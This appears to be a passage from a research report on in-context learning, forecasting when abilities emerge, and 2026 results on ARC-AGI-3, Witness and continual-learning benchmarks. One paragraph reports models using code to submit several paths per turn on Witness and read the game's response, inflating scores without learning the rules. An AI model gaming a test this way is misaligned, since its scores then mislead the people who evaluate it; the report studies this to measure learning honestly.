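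The ideal Bayesian predictor for such a cap can never choose a task outside it, so the transformer again generalised more than its training strictly required. But a 120° cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so the model had trained on most kinds of task before it handled the rest. Some generalisation appeared with caps of only 45°, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere.

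Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of cap size and number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Models trained on too few tasks only memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap learned new tasks inside the cap, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap learned new tasks anywhere. A model can therefore pass a test on new tasks inside its training cap but fail a harder test on tasks outside it. However, when given few examples, the narrowly trained models did better than ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, on tasks like those in their training.

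A model with diverse training may still fail when other conditions change between training and use. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and answers changed form, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks.

More diversity can even do harm. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on line-fitting tasks. Part of the error depends on how the directions in which the training tasks vary match those in which the test tasks vary. They offer a simpler quantity as a guide to how this part behaves:

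$$\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

Each C is a covariance matrix, which records how much the tasks vary in each direction. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A test-task variance of 1 then adds 1/4 to this quantity in the first direction and 4 in the second, 16 times as much. Additional training tasks reduced the error when training and test tasks matched well, but sometimes increased it when they matched badly, because the model fitted the wrong directions more closely. Letey and colleagues found that their full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary, nonlinear transformers. In some cases, training on a different distribution of tasks from the one in the test worked better than training on the same one.

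### In-context learning that fades

All these experiments treat in-context learning as permanent once it appears. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models for much longer and saw it disappear. Their model read eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels. To test for in-context learning, they gave the characters new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence.

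Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, while most of these runs lasted 50 million. Deeper models lost the ability about as quickly as shallower ones. Using more characters slowed the decline, as did a moderately skewed distribution in which a few characters were common and most were rare. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline.

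Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change inside a two-layer network. The network learned in context using an induction head. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each item to the next position. The induction head, in the second layer, uses this information to find an earlier item like the current one and copy the label that followed it.

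When in-context learning faded, the second layer hardly changed. The heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. The network then used its weights to identify the character's label, and output that label if it appeared anywhere in the context, regardless of which image it was next to. If the label was missing from the context, the network did little better than chance. The language models that Min and colleagues tested with random labels behaved similarly.

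Because the two strategies share the second layer, the slow growth of the one that eventually dominates also helps in-context learning start. Singh and colleagues used this account to find a setup in which in-context learning lasts. It requires the context to contain the same image as the question, not another drawing of the same character.

It is unclear whether similar fading happens in large language models. In a full-length run from 2023 with 1,600 characters, each character appeared as the question more than 30,000 times on average. Common facts may recur that often in a language model's training data, but rare ones do not. The ability also declined more slowly when there were more characters, which suggests that rarity helps preserve it. The 2023 paper raises fading as a risk for small models that companies train on unusually large amounts of data. Fading is troubling for forecasters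 because the falling training loss gave no sign of it.

### Predicting which strategy a model adopts

The results so far may look like a list of exceptions, but one formula accounts for a good deal of them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting lines, and classifying items. In each case they worked out the ideal memorising predictor M, which considers only the tasks in training, and the ideal generalising predictor G, which considers the whole family those tasks came from. They then modelled the transformer's output as a mixture of the two:

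$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G, \qquad \eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The function σ turns η into a share between 0 and 1, so a high η means mostly memorising and a low η mostly generalising. N is the number of training steps and D the number of tasks. ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data than the generalising one. ΔK^β measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate this by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and comparing the file sizes. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the transformer's behaviour.

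Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model prefers the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the loss term overtakes it and the model starts to memorise, which is the fading that Singh and colleagues saw. A larger number of tasks makes the list longer and the memorising predictor more complex, while its advantage in loss shrinks. Memorising then takes over later. Setting η to zero gives an equation for N*, the number of steps at which it does:

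$$\big(N^{*}\big)^{1-\alpha} = \frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}$$

If α were 0.5, for example, the left-hand side would be the square root of the number of steps, so doubling the fraction on the right would quadruple the number of steps before the change. With enough tasks, the two predictors give almost the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and the change may never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs and tested the formula on combinations of N and D not used for fitting. Across 72 sets of experimental conditions, it predicted the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for line fitting and 92% agreement for classification. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed transitions departed from the predicted curve.

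Above a threshold number of tasks, Raventós and colleagues saw models move only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues, working on the urn problem, instead saw a slow drift towards memorising even with a high number of tasks. They suggest that the threshold may be the point at which memorising would take longer than the experiment lasts. The threshold did not move when Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model four times as long, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the time needed to memorise can grow steeply with the number of tasks.

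This is strong evidence that the choice between memorising and generalising follows rules. However, the formula can only be used if both predictors are written down in advance, and in these problems almost no other predictors were worth considering. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted it only to sequences from the training tasks, so it does not directly predict how well a model does on new ones. They regard their complexity measure as a crude stand-in for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

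### An alarm before the ability appears

Wurgaft and colleagues use a model's training conditions to predict its behavior. But two runs with identical settings can still develop an ability at different times, because they start from different random weights and train on the data in a different order. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each run would begin copying with induction heads, based on the previous-token head that has to form first.

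Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which earlier passages often recurred, changing only the random seed between runs. The ability to use this repetition counted as present once a model predicted repeated random text better by 2 nats (the units of the training loss) on two checks in a row. It appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm set to go off when the first layer's previous-token score passed 0.10 typically gave 975 steps' notice. The runs' alarms went off in almost the same order as the ability appeared across runs (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

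Howe used half of the runs to work out a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the right answer in all 15 of the others. Without changing the rule, he then applied it to runs with new settings. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new language.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because their language had no repetition or because they had a single layer. The alarm never went off. He then built a language meant to trigger false alarms, in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. There, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction could not form. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in any of the 33 such runs across the study. In the language built to trigger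 false alarms, it also gave earlier warning, with a median of 1,900 steps.

The fixed figure of 975 steps did not survive either. When Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the gap between alarm and ability grew 2.27 times. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm came at about 84% of the time to emergence, which gives a new rule:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

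If the alarm went off at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range in advance and tested it at a learning rate he had not used before, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in all 5 runs. He has no explanation for why the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appears.

These are unusually careful tests for this kind of claim, and Howe reports the predictions that failed. But he worked alone with one graphics card and studied only one ability, whose mechanism was already well understood. He registered his predictions only in his own public code repository. The ability also appeared at fairly similar times in the 30 runs, so always guessing the middle of the range would have been off by at most about 13%.

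Another part of the same study shows how easily such alarms fail. Howe examined 466 runs of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. The alarm with the fewest false positives under normal training gave hardly any warning once he changed the training method, because the change disrupted the same measurements that had prevented false positives.

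He also checked public checkpoints of three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, with up to about a billion weights. In each family, the previous-token head appeared before the ability. All five Pythia models acquired the ability at about the same point, after 2.1 billion tokens. Each configuration had only one training run, so he could not use these models to test forecasts for individual runs. The smallest Pythia model's induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36, so abilities can also fade in real language models, at least small ones.

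### What is missing for frontier models

A forecaster would have to count the tasks in a frontier model's training data before applying any of these thresholds to it. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Translation could count as one task, one task per pair of languages, or thousands of tasks if translating legal contracts differs enough from translating song lyrics. Goddard and colleagues measure the similarity of two tasks by the angle between them, which has no obvious equivalent outside problems like line fitting. No threshold is known for any frontier model, nor are the values of the quantities in the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues.

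Testing a large model on seemingly new tasks would not settle whether it has passed such a threshold, because it may have seen those tasks in training. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training on 30 small image datasets from ten domains, leaving out one domain at a time. Their model could still learn to classify images from the missing domain, sometimes as well as a model trained on one very large dataset. However, the separation was incomplete, because the images first went through a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that covers many of the same subjects.

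Small experiments have given conflicting results on the effect of model size. Kirsch and colleagues needed a large enough model before general learning appeared. Raventós and colleagues found that extra capacity raised the number of training tasks small models needed for general learning, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider models memorised more. Larger language models were better than small ones at following new labels. These results may be consistent if a model needs a certain size to carry out a general procedure, and size beyond that mainly makes memorising easier unless the number of tasks also grows. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a frontier model.

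There may also be no single threshold. Each experiment used one family of tasks, but the text used to train a language model contains many families, some in enormous variety and others in only a handful of examples. A model could learn a general procedure for relabelling categories and nothing comparable for an unusual kind of planning problem. This would fit the uneven results on language models, but it would make forecasting particular abilities much harder than forecasting from one overall measure of diversity.

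Howe lists other obstacles to run-by-run alarms. Most abilities that matter for safety have no known precursor. A company usually trains a frontier model once, so it has no similar runs for calibration and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. The warning is also short. If the 84% figure held for a large model and an ability appeared on day 60 of training, the alarm would come about nine days earlier. That might be enough time to prepare a safety test, but a forecaster looking several years ahead has no training run to monitor.

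## Tests on games whose rules the model must discover

Because training data is often secret, one way to test a model on tasks it hasn't seen is to invent new ones and keep them secret. The best-known tests of this kind are based on a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not its performance at any one task. Performance alone is a poor guide because enough training can produce a superb Go player that learns nothing else. By Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill and one needed ten times as much experience, the other is more intelligent.

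Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests on this idea. Its first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. A game lets the foundation count a player's actions, and so measure how efficiently the player turns information from the game into a working strategy.

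### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 handmade games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. Models learn from the prompt only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply. In one public game, ls20, the player has to discover by trial and error that it carries a symbol, that it must turn the symbol to match a target and reach the goal before running out of energy, and that the refuelling stations work only once.

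Each game has several levels. The first is close to a tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who finishes a level without understanding it usually gets stuck soon after. The designers used only basic concepts such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. The private games are therefore close to unfamiliar tasks in the sense used here, though they are new combinations of familiar parts, like the tasks Tong and colleagues analysed.

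Ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that every game was solved by someone, not that a typical person solves them all.

### How the score works

ARC Prize compares a model's actions with a human baseline, level by level. The baseline h is the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level (the higher of the two middle values when their number is even). If the model finishes in a actions, its level score is

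$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. An unfinished level scores zero. For a game with n levels, of which the model finishes the first k, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels count for more, and high efficiency on early levels cannot make up for unfinished levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The formula in the April 2026 revision of the paper applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, and *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also caps the squared ratio.

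The table shows the scores for a level with a baseline of 10 actions.

| Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 40 | 6% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 10 | 100% |

The first row is ARC Prize's own example, but it cannot occur in an official run. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so this run would end after 50 actions with a score of zero. Any level a model finishes in an official run is therefore worth at least 4%.

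Squaring makes steady progress look abrupt. If successive models needed 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 actions, their scores would rise by about 2, 5, 14 and 75 points. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score until it reaches the cap.

Unfinished levels have a similar effect. If a model plays a six-level game at exactly human pace and has a 50% chance of finishing each level it reaches, its expected score for the game is 9%. With a 70% chance the expected score is 25%, and with a 90% chance it is 64%. A model that played the first level of every six-level game perfectly and then got stuck would score 4.8%, so a score of 0.5% means that the model rarely made much progress.

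A score of 100% is also a high standard. The baseline for each level excludes testers who never finished it, and testers who finished slowly lose points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

These are ARC Prize's own results on the semi-private games, with its standard harness. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI the GPT models.

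| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% |

Zeng and colleagues' list of ARC Prize's results up to September contains no higher score with this harness. The list also shows that progress was uneven. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August, scored 2.1%.

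The figures are not fully comparable. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its report *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that it had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting. Scores can depend heavily on this setting. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's scores range from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

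None of this comes close to explaining a rise of more than 60 points. The three main possible explanations are that the models became better at learning, that the harness kept the models from showing abilities they already had, and that the companies trained their models on similar games.

### Signs of better learning

ARC Prize records every move together with the model's written reasoning, so its staff can look for the point where a model went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The most common failure was to see what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the target picture.

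The models also mistook the games for others they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, an arcade game with a bat and ball. Task recognition failed here in the way the Bayesian account predicts when the right rule is not among the candidates.

In other replays, a model finished a level but learned the wrong rule from it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

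The later replays look quite different. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it played four of them at or above human level. It translated some of the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra kept notes in a compact notation that it invented as it played. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. Another listed the changes to two mechanisms in the required order.

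In a run with a different harness, which let it keep its private reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

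If that pattern holds generally, scores would have risen mainly because models began to finish levels they had been stuck on, not because they gradually wasted fewer moves. The squared formula would then account for less of the jump than one might think.

The replays are good evidence that Astra worked out rules that earlier models missed, but weaker evidence about why it did. ARC Prize used two AI coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, to search the earlier replays for failures, and people then checked the findings. Its account of GPT-5.5's reasoning comes from a special test mode, because the model did not return its reasoning in the normal one. No comparable experiment shows that Astra succeeded because of its notation.

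### What the harness adds

A model can build on its earlier reasoning only if the harness preserves it. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

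OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and a summary replaced the old history when it became too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but the explanation is plausible, since what a model learns in context disappears with that context. (Sol's 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the starting point for this comparison.)

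Zeng and colleagues went much further with a harness they call Schema, in which the model writes down its theory of the game as a computer program. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
2. The harness runs the program on every move recorded so far and reports each wrong prediction, and the model revises the program.
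3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort show how much difference this can make. Every row uses the same weights and the same 25 public games.

| Harness | What the model can keep or use | Score |
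|---|---|---|
| Official | Brief notes and recent moves | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its own reasoning, with summaries of old history | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Saved notes and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A program of the game, checked against all past moves | 96.7% |

With Schema, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 99.2%, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code and about 20% in the official harness. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full version scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when prose notes replaced the program and 52.4% without the checks during play. On one level of a game about fitting pieces together, the version with prose notes kept going back over the connection rules and needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the full version.

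These scores are self-reported and cover only the public games, which are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it cannot confirm that such results are authentic. NVIDIA reports 100% on the same games with its own agent system. A high score on the public games need not involve any learning. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

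A harness can also help on one game and not on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three games, then tried these harnesses on the full public set. One from Duke University let the model run code to look up its past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the paper names as targets, so the comparison mostly shows that the harness's effect varies by game.

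The strongest evidence that the harness matters comes from the semi-private games, where ARC Prize ran the test itself. It gave Astra what it calls a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. Because Astra could keep what it had already worked out, its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. The best result at any setting was 99.9%. Astra had no tools for running code, and nobody gave it the rules.

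So the official series understates what the models could learn, perhaps by different amounts for different models. Some of the rise may reflect better note-taking, since visible notes were the main thing the standard harness let models keep. A model that takes better notes does learn more efficiently under those conditions. But a forecaster who took Sol's 7.8% in July as the limit of what its weights could do would have greatly underestimated the model.

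### Training on similar games

ARC Prize believes that training had already undermined its first two tests, whether or not any company intended it. A company can have a model generate millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

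Some models could have had similar training for ARC-AGI-3. Of the models that Zeng and colleagues list, only Opus 5 and Astra have training data that extend past the test's release in March 2026, and they made the two largest jumps. This is only suggestive, because they were also the newest strong models. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so a model trained on the public games could not simply have memorised the answers. But a company could still have trained its model on a wide range of games with hidden rules. Anthropic has not explained the gain, according to The Decoder.

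One way to test this explanation is to try the same models on other games. In *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the player draws a path across a grid from start to goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After a rejected path, the player sees which cells broke a rule. The model sees the board as text and can save hypotheses about the rules from one turn to the next. The benchmark has 17 private test games with 20 levels each, scored much like ARC-AGI-3. The first five levels of each game mostly introduce the rules, and later levels require longer plans on larger boards.

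| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but only 1.3 times as high on the first five levels of Witness. Astra scored far higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but slightly lower on those Witness levels. One would expect these results if the companies had prepared their models for games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

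Differences between the harnesses could also explain part of the gap. The Witness harness does much of the work that ARC Prize's harness leaves to the model, which helps weaker models most. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with raw pixels, Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5 stayed at about 30. With a minimal harness modelled on that of ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored 3.3 and Opus 5 scored 11.3, more than three times as much. Over all 20 levels in the normal harness, Opus 5 did about five times as well as Opus 4.8. The gains on Witness are still clearly smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3, but the first five levels exaggerate the difference.

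The Decoder reported a public exchange over an earlier round of Witness results. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning said these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the first puzzle may not test novelty and that a lower score on one odd game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness generally, though by much less.

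Ning and colleagues also tested learning the rules separately from using them. On eight public games, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, they gave Opus 5 a plain description of each game's rules. Its score over the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8, while general advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. Opus 5 could play these games almost perfectly once it knew the rules, so its lower score without them came mainly from failing to discover them. The rules raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weights model, only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could not play well even when given the rules. Nobody has published the same test for ARC-AGI-3, where it would show directly how much of a low score comes from a failure to learn.

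Tools can also raise a score without much learning. In a harness that allowed code, Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the private Witness games. The score dropped to 55.3 when Ning and colleagues excluded levels where the code had submitted three or more paths in one turn and used the game's response to find the valid one. It dropped to 4.4 when they counted only levels whose winning moves the model had produced without code. This last figure is too strict a measure of learning, since a model can also use code to test a hypothesis. ARC-AGI-3 limits this kind of trial and error by counting every move, though it does not count a search inside a program like Schema's.

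Training on similar games could itself make a model better at learning, because a large collection of games with hidden rules is a natural set of tasks for meta-learning. Ning and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 games, rewarding it for each level it solved, and then tested it on the 17 private games, whose rules were not in the training set. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. It also improved by an average of 4.1 points on four other kinds of tests, including deciphering invented codes and discovering physical laws. A smaller model with 9 billion weights learned nothing from the same training.

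These gains are small, but they show that training on games can teach a model something about discovering rules in general. A frontier model trained on thousands of grid games might still fail on tasks very different from those games, as the narrowly trained transformers of Goddard and colleagues did.

DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games released in August 2026, is some evidence that the ability to discover rules extends beyond games that use coloured grids. The player sees only short strings of characters and has to discover both the rules and the goal with few lives. Zeng and colleagues reproduce results in which Opus 5 won 71.4% of the games and GPT-5.5 won 25.7% in the basic harness. Opus 5's training data end in May, so it cannot have trained on these games, but it may still have trained on other games with hidden rules. The results include no score for Opus 4.8, so it is unclear how much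 of this ability was new.

The results are strong evidence that some models can now learn unfamiliar tasks of this kind from their own actions. Astra finished nearly all the semi-private games in a single pass, but this does not show whether it improves over repeated playthroughs. It is also unclear how much of the rise in scores since March came from a general improvement in learning and how much from practice on the genre. Finding out would require training two versions of the same frontier model, one with such games and one without. Only the companies could do this, and none has published such a comparison. Extrapolating from the scores would also be risky, because models, prompts and settings all changed between results and the scoring rule exaggerates jumps.

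The games are also unusually favourable for learning because they are deterministic, have fixed goals, and give immediate, unmistakable feedback when a level is finished. ARC Prize calls the test's scope tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. A model that learns a grid game in half as many moves as a person could still be slow to learn a job where the goal shifts and mistakes show up only weeks later.

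## Whether models improve with repeated experience

ARC Prize scores a model on a single pass through each game in ARC-AGI-3. Many jobs would instead require continual learning, in which a system improves over a long series of tasks by keeping and reusing earlier lessons.

A high score at the end of such a series does not show that the system learned anything. Suppose system A scores 80% on each of 40 problems, while system B's score rises from 20% to 50%. A is more useful, but only B's score improved, and B may still have learned nothing if the later problems were easier.

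Progress from one model to the next is separate from a single model's improvement with experience. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Frontier models could barely win this card game a few months earlier, but now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. All of that progress could have come from newer models starting out better, without any model improving from one game to the next.

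### A copy with no memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) separates starting skill from improvement by comparing each system with a copy of itself that starts every problem afresh. The benchmark has six series of problems. The problems in a series share a hidden structure, which the system can discover from its own results but should not know from its training. For each series, two or three experts in the field checked that the work was realistic and that a system with a memory ought to get better at it.

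In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries it did not use. A system that remembers which column marks verified purchases can answer a later question about them with one query, while a copy that had not seen the earlier questions would need two or three. After question 20, some tables are renamed and some columns are split or replaced, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

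The other series consist of:

- 90 radio scans, from which the system maps transmitters that often go silent for long stretches
- 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
- 19 bug fixes in two software projects
- 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer
- 20 sets of survival estimates for a fictional disease, based on five studies that each cover different patients and variables

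The gain is the system's average score with its earlier experience minus its average score without it. Because the series use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25%. A system that goes from 0.85 to 0.90 gains only 0.05, but its normalised gain is higher, at 33%, because it had less room to improve.

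The measure worked as intended on the radio scans. The score is the overlap between the frequencies a system reports as occupied and those actually occupied. Without memory, all twelve systems scored about 0.22, because they could report only the transmitters active in the current scan. With the full history in its context, GPT-5.4 scored 0.51, a normalised gain of 38%.

### Memory systems against plain context

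The simplest systems in the study keep the whole history in the context window, while the others try to manage it. In the notepad system, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code and Codex summarise the history when it gets too long.

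In the table, 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 100 is the maximum. The gain column compares each system with the same system without memory.

| System | Model | Score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4% |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2% |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5% |
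| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8% |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2% |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4% |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2% |

The best system closed about a quarter of the gap between its memoryless score and the maximum. Systems rank differently by score than by gain over their memoryless copies. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, for example, came tenth by score but sixth by gain. In the disease series, it had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest score, because its memoryless copy had done even worse. A large gain can therefore be due as much to a low memoryless score as to good learning.

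Plain context beat most of the dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it clearly outperformed the notepad, Codex and ACE, although a run with ACE cost more than three times as much. Mem0 improved as much as plain context but scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did better with a notepad. The series are also short enough to favour plain context. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer, and a system that works for months cannot keep its whole history in context.

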